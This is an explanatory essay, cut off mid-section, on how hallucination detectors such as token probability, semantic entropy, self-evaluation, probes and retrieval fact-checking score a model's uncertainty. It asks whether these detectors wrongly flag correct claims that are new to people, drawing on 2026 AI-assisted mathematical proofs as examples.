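# Model uncertainty and human novelty in judging surprising AI claims

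## Uncertain to the model, new to people: four combinations

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large amount of human writing and replies to text with text. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and in 2026 they used them to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. Some of the output is false but reads as smoothly as the rest, so researchers have built detectors that score an answer's risk of being wrong. Many detectors rely on the model's own uncertainty, for instance on how much its answers vary when someone asks it the same question several times.

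A model's uncertainty about a claim is separate from whether the claim is new to people. A model can be uncertain about a fact that every specialist knows, and it can put nearly all its probability on a statement that no one has ever written down. The distinction mattered little in practice when models mostly repeated what people had published, because people could look up nearly every correct answer. It matters more now that some correct answers are new to people, because a filter that removes errors may remove those answers too.

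### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question may get a different answer on each run.

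TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions that researchers often use for testing, includes a question about Greenland's national animal. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a small model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "polar bear", 0.30 to "musk ox", and the remaining 0.15 to other animals. About 55 in a hundred samples would then name the polar bear. For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities multiply, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. Long answers therefore have low probabilities even when the model has little uncertainty about their content. Detectors can reduce this problem, for example by comparing the meanings of several samples.

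### What counts as a hallucination

Most people use "hallucination" loosely to mean a fluent output that is false or unsupported, but researchers disagree on the exact definition. Early work on text generation applied the word to output that departed from a source document. Later definitions also included output that conflicts with facts about the world or with the user's instructions. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, define hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs, and in their experiments they count any answer that differs from the test's answer key. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want a narrower definition that counts only confident wrong answers. Under their definition, a model that outputs "I don't know" has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated.

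Their audit covered papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should keep the two apart, but only four reported having done so. The confusion also affects results. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods, the detection methods flagged openly hedged answers more often than confident wrong ones. A good detection score may therefore partly reflect how well a method detects hedging, which readers can spot unaided.

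Both definitions compare the model's output with a gold answer, meaning the one the test makers have on file. If nobody has found the correct answer yet, it can't be on file. Either the question never enters the test, or the output fails to match the gold answer and the scorer counts it as a hallucination. This hardly matters for quiz questions, but it means that a detector's score on such a test gives no direct evidence about how it handles a discovery.

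### Five measures, with small numbers

A model is calibrated when the confidence it assigns to claims matches how often those claims are right. If it assigns 70% confidence to each of twenty claims and fourteen are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only eight are right, it is overconfident.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer scores higher in three of them (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. For example, a model that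 is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter accepts correct answers and flags wrong ones. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the filter accepts. Suppose a model gives 600 correct answers and 400 wrong ones, and a filter accepts 480 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones. The filter's precision is 480 out of 560, or about 86%, and its recall is 480 out of 600, or 80%.

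Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of correct answers before any filtering (60% in that example). Suppose only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the same filter still passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It now accepts 80 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so precision drops to 31%.

Low base rates are realistic on hard questions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settle 372 major open problems in mathematics. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the system had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. The share of its answers that were correct could be higher, since it may have offered no answer to many of the problems. Still, anyone filtering a model's attempts at open problems should expect a rate closer to the 10% case than to the 60% case.

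### Unsure by which measure, and in which model

Model uncertainty is how unsure a model is of a claim, and the phrase has a definite meaning only when the measure is stated. Simhi and colleagues describe the simplest measure, the probability that the model assigns to the answer token. Others use the whole distribution over tokens, the spread of meanings across samples, or the confidence the model reports in words when asked, which is often unreliable. These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer.

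Any such number also applies to only one model. Simhi and colleagues asked three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) quiz questions and found that the models answered different questions wrong even where they shared the relevant knowledge, so the researchers built a separate test set for each model.

A model's errors can also depend on how a question is worded. Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if some rephrasing brought out the correct answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Adding more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so they treat the labels as diagnostics that depend on the test rather than as fixed properties of the model. In their data, however, the labels stabilized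 after about ten paraphrases.

How uncertain a model appears also depends on when someone measures it. An answer can look unlikely under the model's base policy, which is its distribution over outputs before any search, selection or further training, but look strong later. The best-known example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016.

A mathematical case from August 2026 shows how much can change between stages. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where its value is zero) encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is the conjecture that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. According to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member at Anthropic who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased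 version of the company's model, Claude, to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, mostly with messages such as "keep going". Over a day and a half, about 60 copies of the model, coordinated by Claude, arrived at a proof that the share is at least 67.2%.

Anthropic describes Claude as skeptical at first and thinks this may be because it was trained on text about how hard open problems are. "Skeptical" is Anthropic's description of the model's messages, and nobody reports a probability. The skepticism also seems to have been about whether Claude would make any progress, and someone can doubt that without doubting that a particular inequality holds.

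### New to whom

A claim has human novelty if a stated group of people is not yet familiar with it. The group may be one expert, a whole field, or everyone whose work is in the written record. Most correct answers people get from a model are new to the person asking but familiar to someone else, so readers learn little from the word "new" unless they know which group it refers to.

The 67.2% bound was new to the field, though all its ingredients had been published. Claude combined recent papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Anthropic describes separate checks for truth and novelty. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument, and Claude and another staff member wrote a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. To check novelty, copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers and searched them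 for the result. This search is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, which settles the question it addresses. Finding the bound would have shown that it was old, but not finding it shows only that it was absent from those 54 papers.

Whether a result is new also depends on when it is judged. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. From then on, the 67.2% result was a weak consequence of a stronger theorem.

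The strength of an assertion is part of the claim. In 2025, every number theorist was familiar with the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is probably true, but nobody held that it was a theorem. So a group has a claim when its members already hold it as strongly as the model asserts it. People can also have false claims in this sense, and often do.

### New is not the same as surprising

Human surprise is how far a claim goes against what a stated group expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new, but mathematicians had for generations expected the hypothesis to be true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls it a statement "everyone believed was true, yet nobody could prove". Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume it.

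The Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, was refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis held that for some fixed *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This is eventually smaller than any fixed positive multiple of *n*, so no such *c* exists.

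There is unusually good evidence of what at least one expert had expected, because Gasarch wrote a note about two years earlier and later published it unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In the note, he describes the hypothesis as a common belief in the field, based on many people's failure to find faster algorithms. He admits that this failure is not mathematical evidence, but he shared the belief. AI systems had since refuted three of his favourite assumptions about which problems are hard. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he counted himself right on one of the four.

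Surprise comes in degrees. Another of the three assumptions concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero. The assumption was that no algorithm can solve it in *n*² steps with the exponent lowered by any fixed amount. Anthropic's model found an algorithm that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, so the conjecture is false. Gasarch remarks that 1.9992 is close to 2 and still doubts that anyone can do much better, so most of what he expected about 3SUM has survived.

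A reader who rejects an AI's claim as "too surprising" could be surprised by its content, its timing or the method behind it, but only surprise at the content bears directly on whether the claim is true. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that Alpöge's announcement came as a huge surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. Both remarks concern the event and its timing, and neither writer had expected the hypothesis to be false. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes surprise at a method. Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full one, to need new concepts, but the proof OpenAI released in October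 connected old ones.

### The four combinations

If the model is either confident or unsure, and the claim either familiar or new to the relevant people, there are four combinations.

| | Familiar to people | New to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Model confident** | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | 48,271,903 × 77,310,469 = 3,731,923,460,452,507 (from a model with a calculator). |
| **Model unsure** | The polar bear is Greenland's national animal (from the small model that gives it 0.55). | At least 67.2% of the relevant zeta zeros lie on the line (early in Claude's attempt). |

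The multiplication example shows that a new claim can be dull. There are roughly four million billion different pairs of eight-digit numbers, so very probably no person had multiplied this pair before. A model that sends the numbers to a calculator will return the same product in every sample, so the model is confident in the new claim, and nobody is surprised by it. New claims of this kind are easy to produce in any quantity, so a report that a model "generates new knowledge" may refer to claims as dull as this one.

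*HACK* contains a similar grid that also crosses certainty with knowledge, but there "knowledge" means whether the model's parameters hold the correct answer, regardless of what people know. Simhi and colleagues sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly and consistently when asked directly. They then test the sorting by steering, which means altering the model's internal activations to push it toward the truth. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors where the model had the answer stored and under 8% where it did not, so the distinction seems real. People already have the answers to the questions in these experiments, so the experiments don't cover the right-hand column of the table above.

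### Eight cases, and two that look alike

Each combination contains both true and false claims. The next table also shows what happens when a simple detector flags every claim the model is unsure of and passes the rest.

| | The claim is right | The claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident, familiar** | Canberra is the capital of Australia. It passes, as it should. | 3-SAT needs exponential time (a common belief until October 2026). It passes: a missed error. |
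| **Unsure, familiar** | The polar bear is Greenland's national animal. The detector flags it: a false alarm. | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The detector flags it, as it should. |
| **Confident, new** | The product is 3,731,923,460,452,507. It passes, as it should. | The product is 3,731,924,763,793,888. It passes: a missed error. |
| **Unsure, new** | At least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The detector flags it: a false alarm on a new truth. | One of Claude's 650 failed ideas proves the Riemann hypothesis. The detector flags it, as it should. |

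The wrong product in the third row comes from a small slip. Suppose that every time the model copies the second number into the calculator, it swaps the last two digits, entering 77,310,496 instead of 77,310,469. Ten samples then agree with one another, just as they would without the slip.

An uncertainty score depends only on the shape of the model's output distribution, not on whether the claim is true or what people already know. One simple score is the share of samples that disagree with the most common answer, which is zero in both cases here. Such scores can help identify wrong answers because a model that lacks a fact tends to guess, and its guesses often vary. But when all the samples agree, the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

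A quick outside check tells the two products apart. The first number ends in 3 and the second in 9, and 3 times 9 is 27, so the product must end in 7. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a finished answer, such as a pupil checking last digits or a program checking a proof. The last-digit check works here because it uses information about the claim, while the score uses only information about the model.

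Confident errors are common enough to matter. Simhi and colleagues looked for cases where a model had the correct answer stored but gave a wrong one with high certainty. They found rates between 9% and 43%, in both pre-trained models and models further trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot of existing methods.

The claim that confident truths and confident errors look alike applies only to scores computed from a model's outputs. The model's internal activations contain more information than its output probabilities, and the activations behind a copying slip may differ from those behind a correct calculation. Kim and colleagues found internal signals more informative than output-level ones for confabulations. Simhi and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that read the activations) on confident errors and beat general-purpose methods by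 1 to 5%. But the probes learned from examples already marked right or wrong, and new claims have no such labels until someone checks them. Neither experiment tested whether a probe trained on quiz questions carries over to new mathematics.

### Two false-alarm rates

False alarms occur in the left-hand column of the second table, among the true claims. Whether detectors are harder on discoveries than on common knowledge comes down to a comparison of two rates:

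- the familiar false-alarm rate: of the true claims that people already have, the share that the detector flags;
- the new-truth false-alarm rate: of the true claims that people do not yet have, the share that the detector flags.

Either rate alone would mislead. A detector that flags 60% of new true claims seems biased against new claims, but if it also flags 60% of familiar true claims, it is equally strict with both. If it flags only 20% of the familiar ones, a true claim is three times as likely to be discarded when it is new.

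Ordinary recall can hide such a gap. The filter in the earlier example has a recall of 80%, so its false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus recall, means it flags 20% of true answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 true answers are new, and a detector flags all 20 along with 180 of the 980 familiar ones. It has flagged 200 true answers, so its recall is still 80% even though it flagged every new one.

For a fair comparison, the detector must apply the same threshold to both groups, and the groups should be about equally difficult. New truths from research are usually hard, and models are less sure of hard things whether or not people already know them, so a raw gap between the two rates might come entirely from difficulty. The multiplication shows that novelty alone need not raise uncertainty, since that product would pass the detector more easily than Greenland's polar bear.

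The harder requirement is to establish which of the new claims are true without relying on the detector. In mathematics this is now sometimes quick. The day after Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean code, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after several independently written checkers had accepted it. A new claim in medicine or history has no such checker, and its truth may stay unsettled for years. The new-truth false-alarm rate is therefore easiest to measure in fields where people can check the claims themselves and so least need a detector.

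## How detectors measure a model's own uncertainty

Whether a detector flags discoveries more often than familiar truths depends first on what it computes. Some detectors look up outside evidence, while the rest use only what the model produces. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under the same conditions, sorts them into three levels of access. Black-box detectors need only the text of the answers, gray-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors read the model's internal activations. People outside the company that made a closed model can usually run only black-box detectors, or gray-box ones as well if the company shares token probabilities.

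### Token probability

The detectors that need the least computation use the probabilities that a model already computes as it writes. Their input is one answer and the probability of each of its tokens. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the detector takes the negative natural logarithm of each (0.11, 0.22 and 0.69) and averages them to get 0.34. Averaging keeps an answer from scoring worse just because it is long. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of this average, here about 1.41. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has probability 1.

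A variant, token entropy, takes in the tokens that the model could have chosen instead:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For the small model that gave 0.55 to the polar bear, 0.30 to the musk ox and 0.15 to everything else, entropy is about 0.97 nats if "everything else" counts as one option. Some researchers use only the first token of the answer, or the gap between the two most probable tokens (0.25 here).

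A model can word the same answer in many ways. Its probability is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The city is Paris", so each may have a low probability even when the model has no uncertainty about the city.

### Agreement among samples

A detector can avoid the wording problem by asking the model the question again. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, takes one answer as the main one, draws several more, and checks whether each extra answer supports or contradicts each sentence of the main one. A second, smaller model usually does the checking. It is trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the simplest version, if two of five extra answers contradict a sentence, that sentence gets a risk score of 0.4.

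The method needs no token probabilities, so it works on closed models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) states the method's underlying assumption that true answers should agree with one another more than made-up ones do. This often holds when a model is guessing, but the miscopied product from the multiplication example would get a perfect score because it is identical in all ten samples.

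### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas with a three-step procedure that computes entropy over meanings instead of tokens.

1. Draw several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, according to a natural language inference model.
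3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers that fall into group *k*.

Suppose seven of ten answers name the polar bear in one wording or another, two the musk ox and one the Arctic fox. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For ten samples, it can range from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ in meaning.

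Semantic entropy gives one score to the question rather than one to each answer, so the polar bear, the musk ox and the fox all get the same 0.80. If the answer that appeared only once were right, semantic entropy would not show it, and an agreement score would rate that answer the riskiest of the three because the other nine answers differ from it.

Papers also differ on the third step. The version above counts answers, while another weights each answer by its probability. *HACK* (Simhi et al.) averages −log *p* over the groups without weighting them by size. With the shares from the example, that gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, so a threshold from one paper may be meaningless in another.

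The method takes a lot of computation, because ten answers form 45 pairs and checking entailment in both directions can take 90 calls to the second model. It is also noisy. If a model gives a different meaning 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it in about 35% of cases, and the score will be 0. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce both problems by using token probabilities as well. If one sampled sentence has a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6, however few samples there are. Their estimator matched the original method's detection quality with 59% as many samples.

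Farquhar and his co-authors aimed the method only at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run may well give a different one. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) also found that semantic entropy worked on errors caused by missing knowledge but generally failed on answers that contradicted a text the model had been given. For example, suppose a passage wrongly states that Google was founded in 2001, and the model is told to answer from the passage. If it answers "1998" every time, its entropy is zero and the date is correct, but the test counts the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

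### Several right answers

Entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* uses the request "Name a way to measure the Hubble constant" (the rate at which the universe expands). Good answers include the distance ladder, which uses stars and supernovae of known brightness, and the delay between several images of the same distant quasar. If a model can name four sound methods and picks each a quarter of the time, its semantic entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, well above the 0.80 of the model that was guessing about Greenland.

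Statisticians call this kind of spread aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. Park and Cho write a model's total uncertainty as the sum of the two. The aleatoric part is the model's semantic entropy. The epistemic part is the average distance between its distribution over meanings and those of other models that the same training data could have produced. In practice there is only one trained model, so they approximate the epistemic part by asking the model for an answer, showing it that answer, and asking again. If seeing the first answer changes the next one, they treat that as a sign of ignorance, assuming that correct answers would be independent of one another. The assumption is shaky for requests like this one, because someone who has just named the distance ladder might sensibly name something else the second time.

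The problem matters for research questions because they often have more than one good answer. If a model gave ten different valid proofs of a theorem, a detector could count them as ten meanings and assign the highest possible entropy. Asking only whether the theorem is true would remove that variation, but would also omit most of what a mathematician wants to see.

### Asking the model whether it is right

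A detector can also ask the model directly. In P(True), a method from 2022, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". A simpler method is to have the model write its confidence as a number, such as 80%. This works with any chatbot, but it did poorly in *OpenHalDet*. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, written confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, against 0.68 to 0.69 for three methods that compare samples.

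Self-evaluation can catch mistakes that a second look would reveal. It helps less when the model has learned something false, because the same weights produce both the answer and the evaluation.

### Probes

A probe is a classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. To train one, researchers collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, record the activations for each, and fit the probe to predict the label from the activations. The trained probe then needs only a single pass through the model to score a new answer's risk of being wrong.

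Some probes are trained to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, which avoids having to sample several answers at test time. Their training doesn't require labels for which answers are correct, but semantic entropy misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### How the old methods compare now

Most of these methods date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines. Li and colleagues tested them on 17 datasets with four open models, using the same answers and the same five extra samples for every detector. The table gives AUROC for two of those models. The question-answering column averages several datasets, and the mathematics one averages two sets of school-level word problems.

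| Method | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT (with language inference) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) style | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Written confidence | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
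| Probe trained on right and wrong answers (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The trained probe is best or close to it in most columns, but no method is best in all of them. Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly. It does worse than perplexity, which takes almost no compute, in all four columns, and is no better than chance on mathematics with Llama.

Semantic entropy has done better in other tests. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that it had the highest AUROC on the TriviaQA quiz questions, at 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a correctness probe and 0.65 for the probability of the whole answer. Every method in that study did much worse on a set of medical questions. The gap between the two studies may come from the number of samples, the mix of datasets, or the way each study turned token probabilities into a score. A single AUROC figure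 for semantic entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it.

Recent work tends to combine uncertainty signals. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that token-level and meaning-level uncertainty fail in different cases, so it pools the token probabilities of all the samples already drawn to compute semantic entropy. Errors that a model makes consistently and confidently were still hard to identify.

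### What people know is not an input

None of these detectors, including probes, uses what people know as an input. For example, a detector running on a model whose training ended in September 2026 would give the claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time the same score before and after the October refutation, apart from random variation in sampling.

The formulas don't treat a claim differently because it is new to people. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly want a method that works on "new and unseen questions to which humans might not know the answer". Human knowledge still affects the measurements indirectly, through the text the model learned from and the labels that probes learn from.

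### Doubt mixed with unfamiliarity

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model is trained to predict human writing. The software adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of whatever token came next in a document. A low probability therefore means that similar text seldom continues this way. The statement may be false, but it may also be true and rare, oddly worded, on a subject few people write about, or not yet written down. A popular mistake gets a high probability because people keep repeating it. Later training to follow instructions changes these probabilities, so a finished chatbot's probabilities are based on a forecast of human text but no longer match it exactly.

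*An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that detectors based on entropy or likelihood assume hallucinated content differs statistically from the training text or the context. The paper argues that this assumption is especially limiting for explanations, which may need to introduce concepts or causes that nobody has observed.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token-level scores could identify errors in 157 short biographies by ChatGPT. The biographies contained 18,785 entities, which are small units of meaning such as a date or a place name, and about 15% of them were wrong. One of the scores was plain likelihood, for which Llama3-8B computed the probabilities. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, this score flagged 74% of the wrong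 entities, and 18% of the entities it flagged were wrong.

Those figures imply many false alarms. Out of 1,000 entities, 150 are wrong. The detector catches 111 of these but flags about 617 entities in total, so it also flags about 506 of the 850 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of about 60%. Flagging entities at random would have a precision of 0.15, so this detector barely improves on chance.

The position of the false alarms is consistent with the idea that token probability predicts what will be written next. Likelihood raised more false alarms near the beginning of sentences, although the biographies' errors were concentrated near the end. Of the first six words of a sentence, 9% were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. A sentence can begin in many ways, so its first words are hard to predict whether or not they are true. Later in the sentence, far fewer continuations fit, so even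 a false one can have a high probability.

Focus, the best of the five scores, uses only keywords, passes a word's uncertainty on to later words that depend on it, and adjusts each token's probability for how rare the token is in ordinary documents. The rarity adjustment is meant to reduce the effect of unfamiliarity. Focus had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.66, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 19%. It still flagged accurate names, including the film title "A Bronx Tale".

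ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but other models computed the probabilities, so the scores measure one model's uncertainty about another model's text. This limits what the rates show about a model's own uncertainty. ChatGPT may have assigned a high probability to a name that was unlikely under Llama. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 scoring models and found that the choice made little difference to the results, but none of the 17 had written the text.

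Detectors that compare samples avoid the wording problem but not this one, because the samples come from the same distribution. An answer to which the model assigns a low probability will rarely appear among ten samples, and when it does, the other nine will usually contradict it.

### Labels from settled questions

The second route affects probes trained on right and wrong answers, because they learn from questions that people have already settled. In *OpenHalDet*, for instance, another language model marked each answer by comparing it with the reference answers.

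A probe trained in this way could be detecting something general, such as the traces of a calculation that went through without conflict, or it could be detecting how familiar a fact is, because models most often get well-known facts right. The two signals mostly agree on settled questions, so testing the probe on more of them will not show which signal it has learned. A claim that is both new and correct can separate the two, because a probe that has learned the general signal will accept the claim, while one that has learned familiarity will wrongly flag it.

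Evidence on how well probes transfer is mixed. When Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from one style of prompt and tested them on errors from another, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, but both sets of errors came from the same quiz questions. Hajji and colleagues warn that detectors trained on internal features usually depend on labels from a particular dataset, which limits how far they generalize.

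### Confident errors

Missed errors are the opposite failure. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the right answer stored. They kept only questions that a model got right on every one of several attempts, then asked them again in a new setting, for example after a message in the voice of a child who needs help with a school project. Of the answers that became wrong, between 10% and 40% exceeded a threshold of certainty.

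*HACK*, by a larger team that includes the same researchers, repeated the experiment with more natural prompts, which produced the 9% to 43% range mentioned earlier. Even harmless-looking prompts can cause such errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after being instructed to be truthful and accurate.

The 43% is a share of errors, not of all answers. In *HACK*, a new prompt caused errors on only 3% to 14% of the questions that the model could answer. Even if the highest figures occurred together, confident errors would make up about 6% of those questions.

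"High certainty" is relative too. The researchers used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which for one model was a first-token probability of just 0.5. But they chose the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than it would have been with the natural mix of answers.

Measuring certainty by semantic entropy reduced the share of these errors that counted as certain for some models but not for others. For the basic version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the share was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. For the version further trained to follow instructions, it was 29% and 31%. That training also generally raised certainty. About a fifth of the basic model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the trained model's errors had 0.9 or more. The larger Gemma-2-27B was as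 certain of its errors as the 9B version.

Simhi and colleagues found that a model's confident errors overlap across prompt settings more than chance would predict. They measured overlap as the number of confident errors common to two settings divided by the number in either. With confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap averaged 26% to 41% depending on the model, compared with 5% to 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. If confident errors were just the tail of a noisy distribution, different prompts should produce different ones, so noise alone would not explain the difference.

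In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers agree, and found that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is 0 for all of them, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The paper instead uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they don't preserve the logits' overall size. For example, two candidate tokens with logits of 12 and 7 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 4 and −1. A score based on the overall size raised the AUROC on unanimous answers to between 0.59 and 0.67.

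Ma and colleagues' explanation is that large logits indicate that the model had enough training on that sort of material. If that is right, their remedy would add suspicion to any claim on an unfamiliar subject, even a true discovery. They tested it only on questions with known answers, so nobody yet knows how much it would affect the judging of discoveries.

### What hallucination papers have measured

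Every figure so far depends on which outputs a study counts as hallucinations. The October 2026 audit by Kim and colleagues covered 91 papers, about 77% of which used uncertainty to detect hallucinations or as a proxy for them. The researchers re-tested 14 methods, including seven detectors of this kind, on two quiz datasets with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for a confident error that persists however the question is rephrased, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for an arbitrary error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors gave an average risk score of 0.61 to openly hedged answers, 0.54 to confabulations in Kim's sense, and 0.43 to semantic illusions, which are errors that at least one rephrasing corrects.

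The researchers then added an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, and hedged answers rose from 2% to 32%. On average, the detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations, up from 34%, though results varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. The higher miss rate makes sense, because once a model expresses the uncertainty it can, the errors that remain are the ones that show least in its output.

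As models get better at admitting doubt, output-level scores may keep flagging hedged answers, including correct ones. For example, Claude's early messages about the zeta zeros were skeptical, but the attempt ended in a proof. Kim and colleagues scored hedged answers only where they were wrong, so their data do not show how often correct hedged answers would also be flagged.

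## Detectors that compare a claim with the written record

Retrieval-based fact-checkers, another large class of detectors, split an output into separate claims, search a collection of documents for evidence on each, and label each claim according to what the search finds. Unlike detectors that measure uncertainty, they rely on what people have written about a claim. Human novelty directly affects their verdicts because no document can support a claim that nobody has published.

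### One system, step by step

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. Saeed and Razniewski then fact-checked samples of the articles in three steps.

1. **Extract.** A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, reads an article and lists up to ten claims. Each claim must name the subject, make a single statement and contain no opinion.
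2. **Retrieve.** The software fetches the Wikipedia article on the subject. In a second version of the check, it takes up to three pages from 133 vetted sites, such as other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers. It searches only for the subject's name, so the generated article can't influence which evidence comes back.
3. **Label.** GPT-4.1-nano compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. "Insufficient" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim either way.

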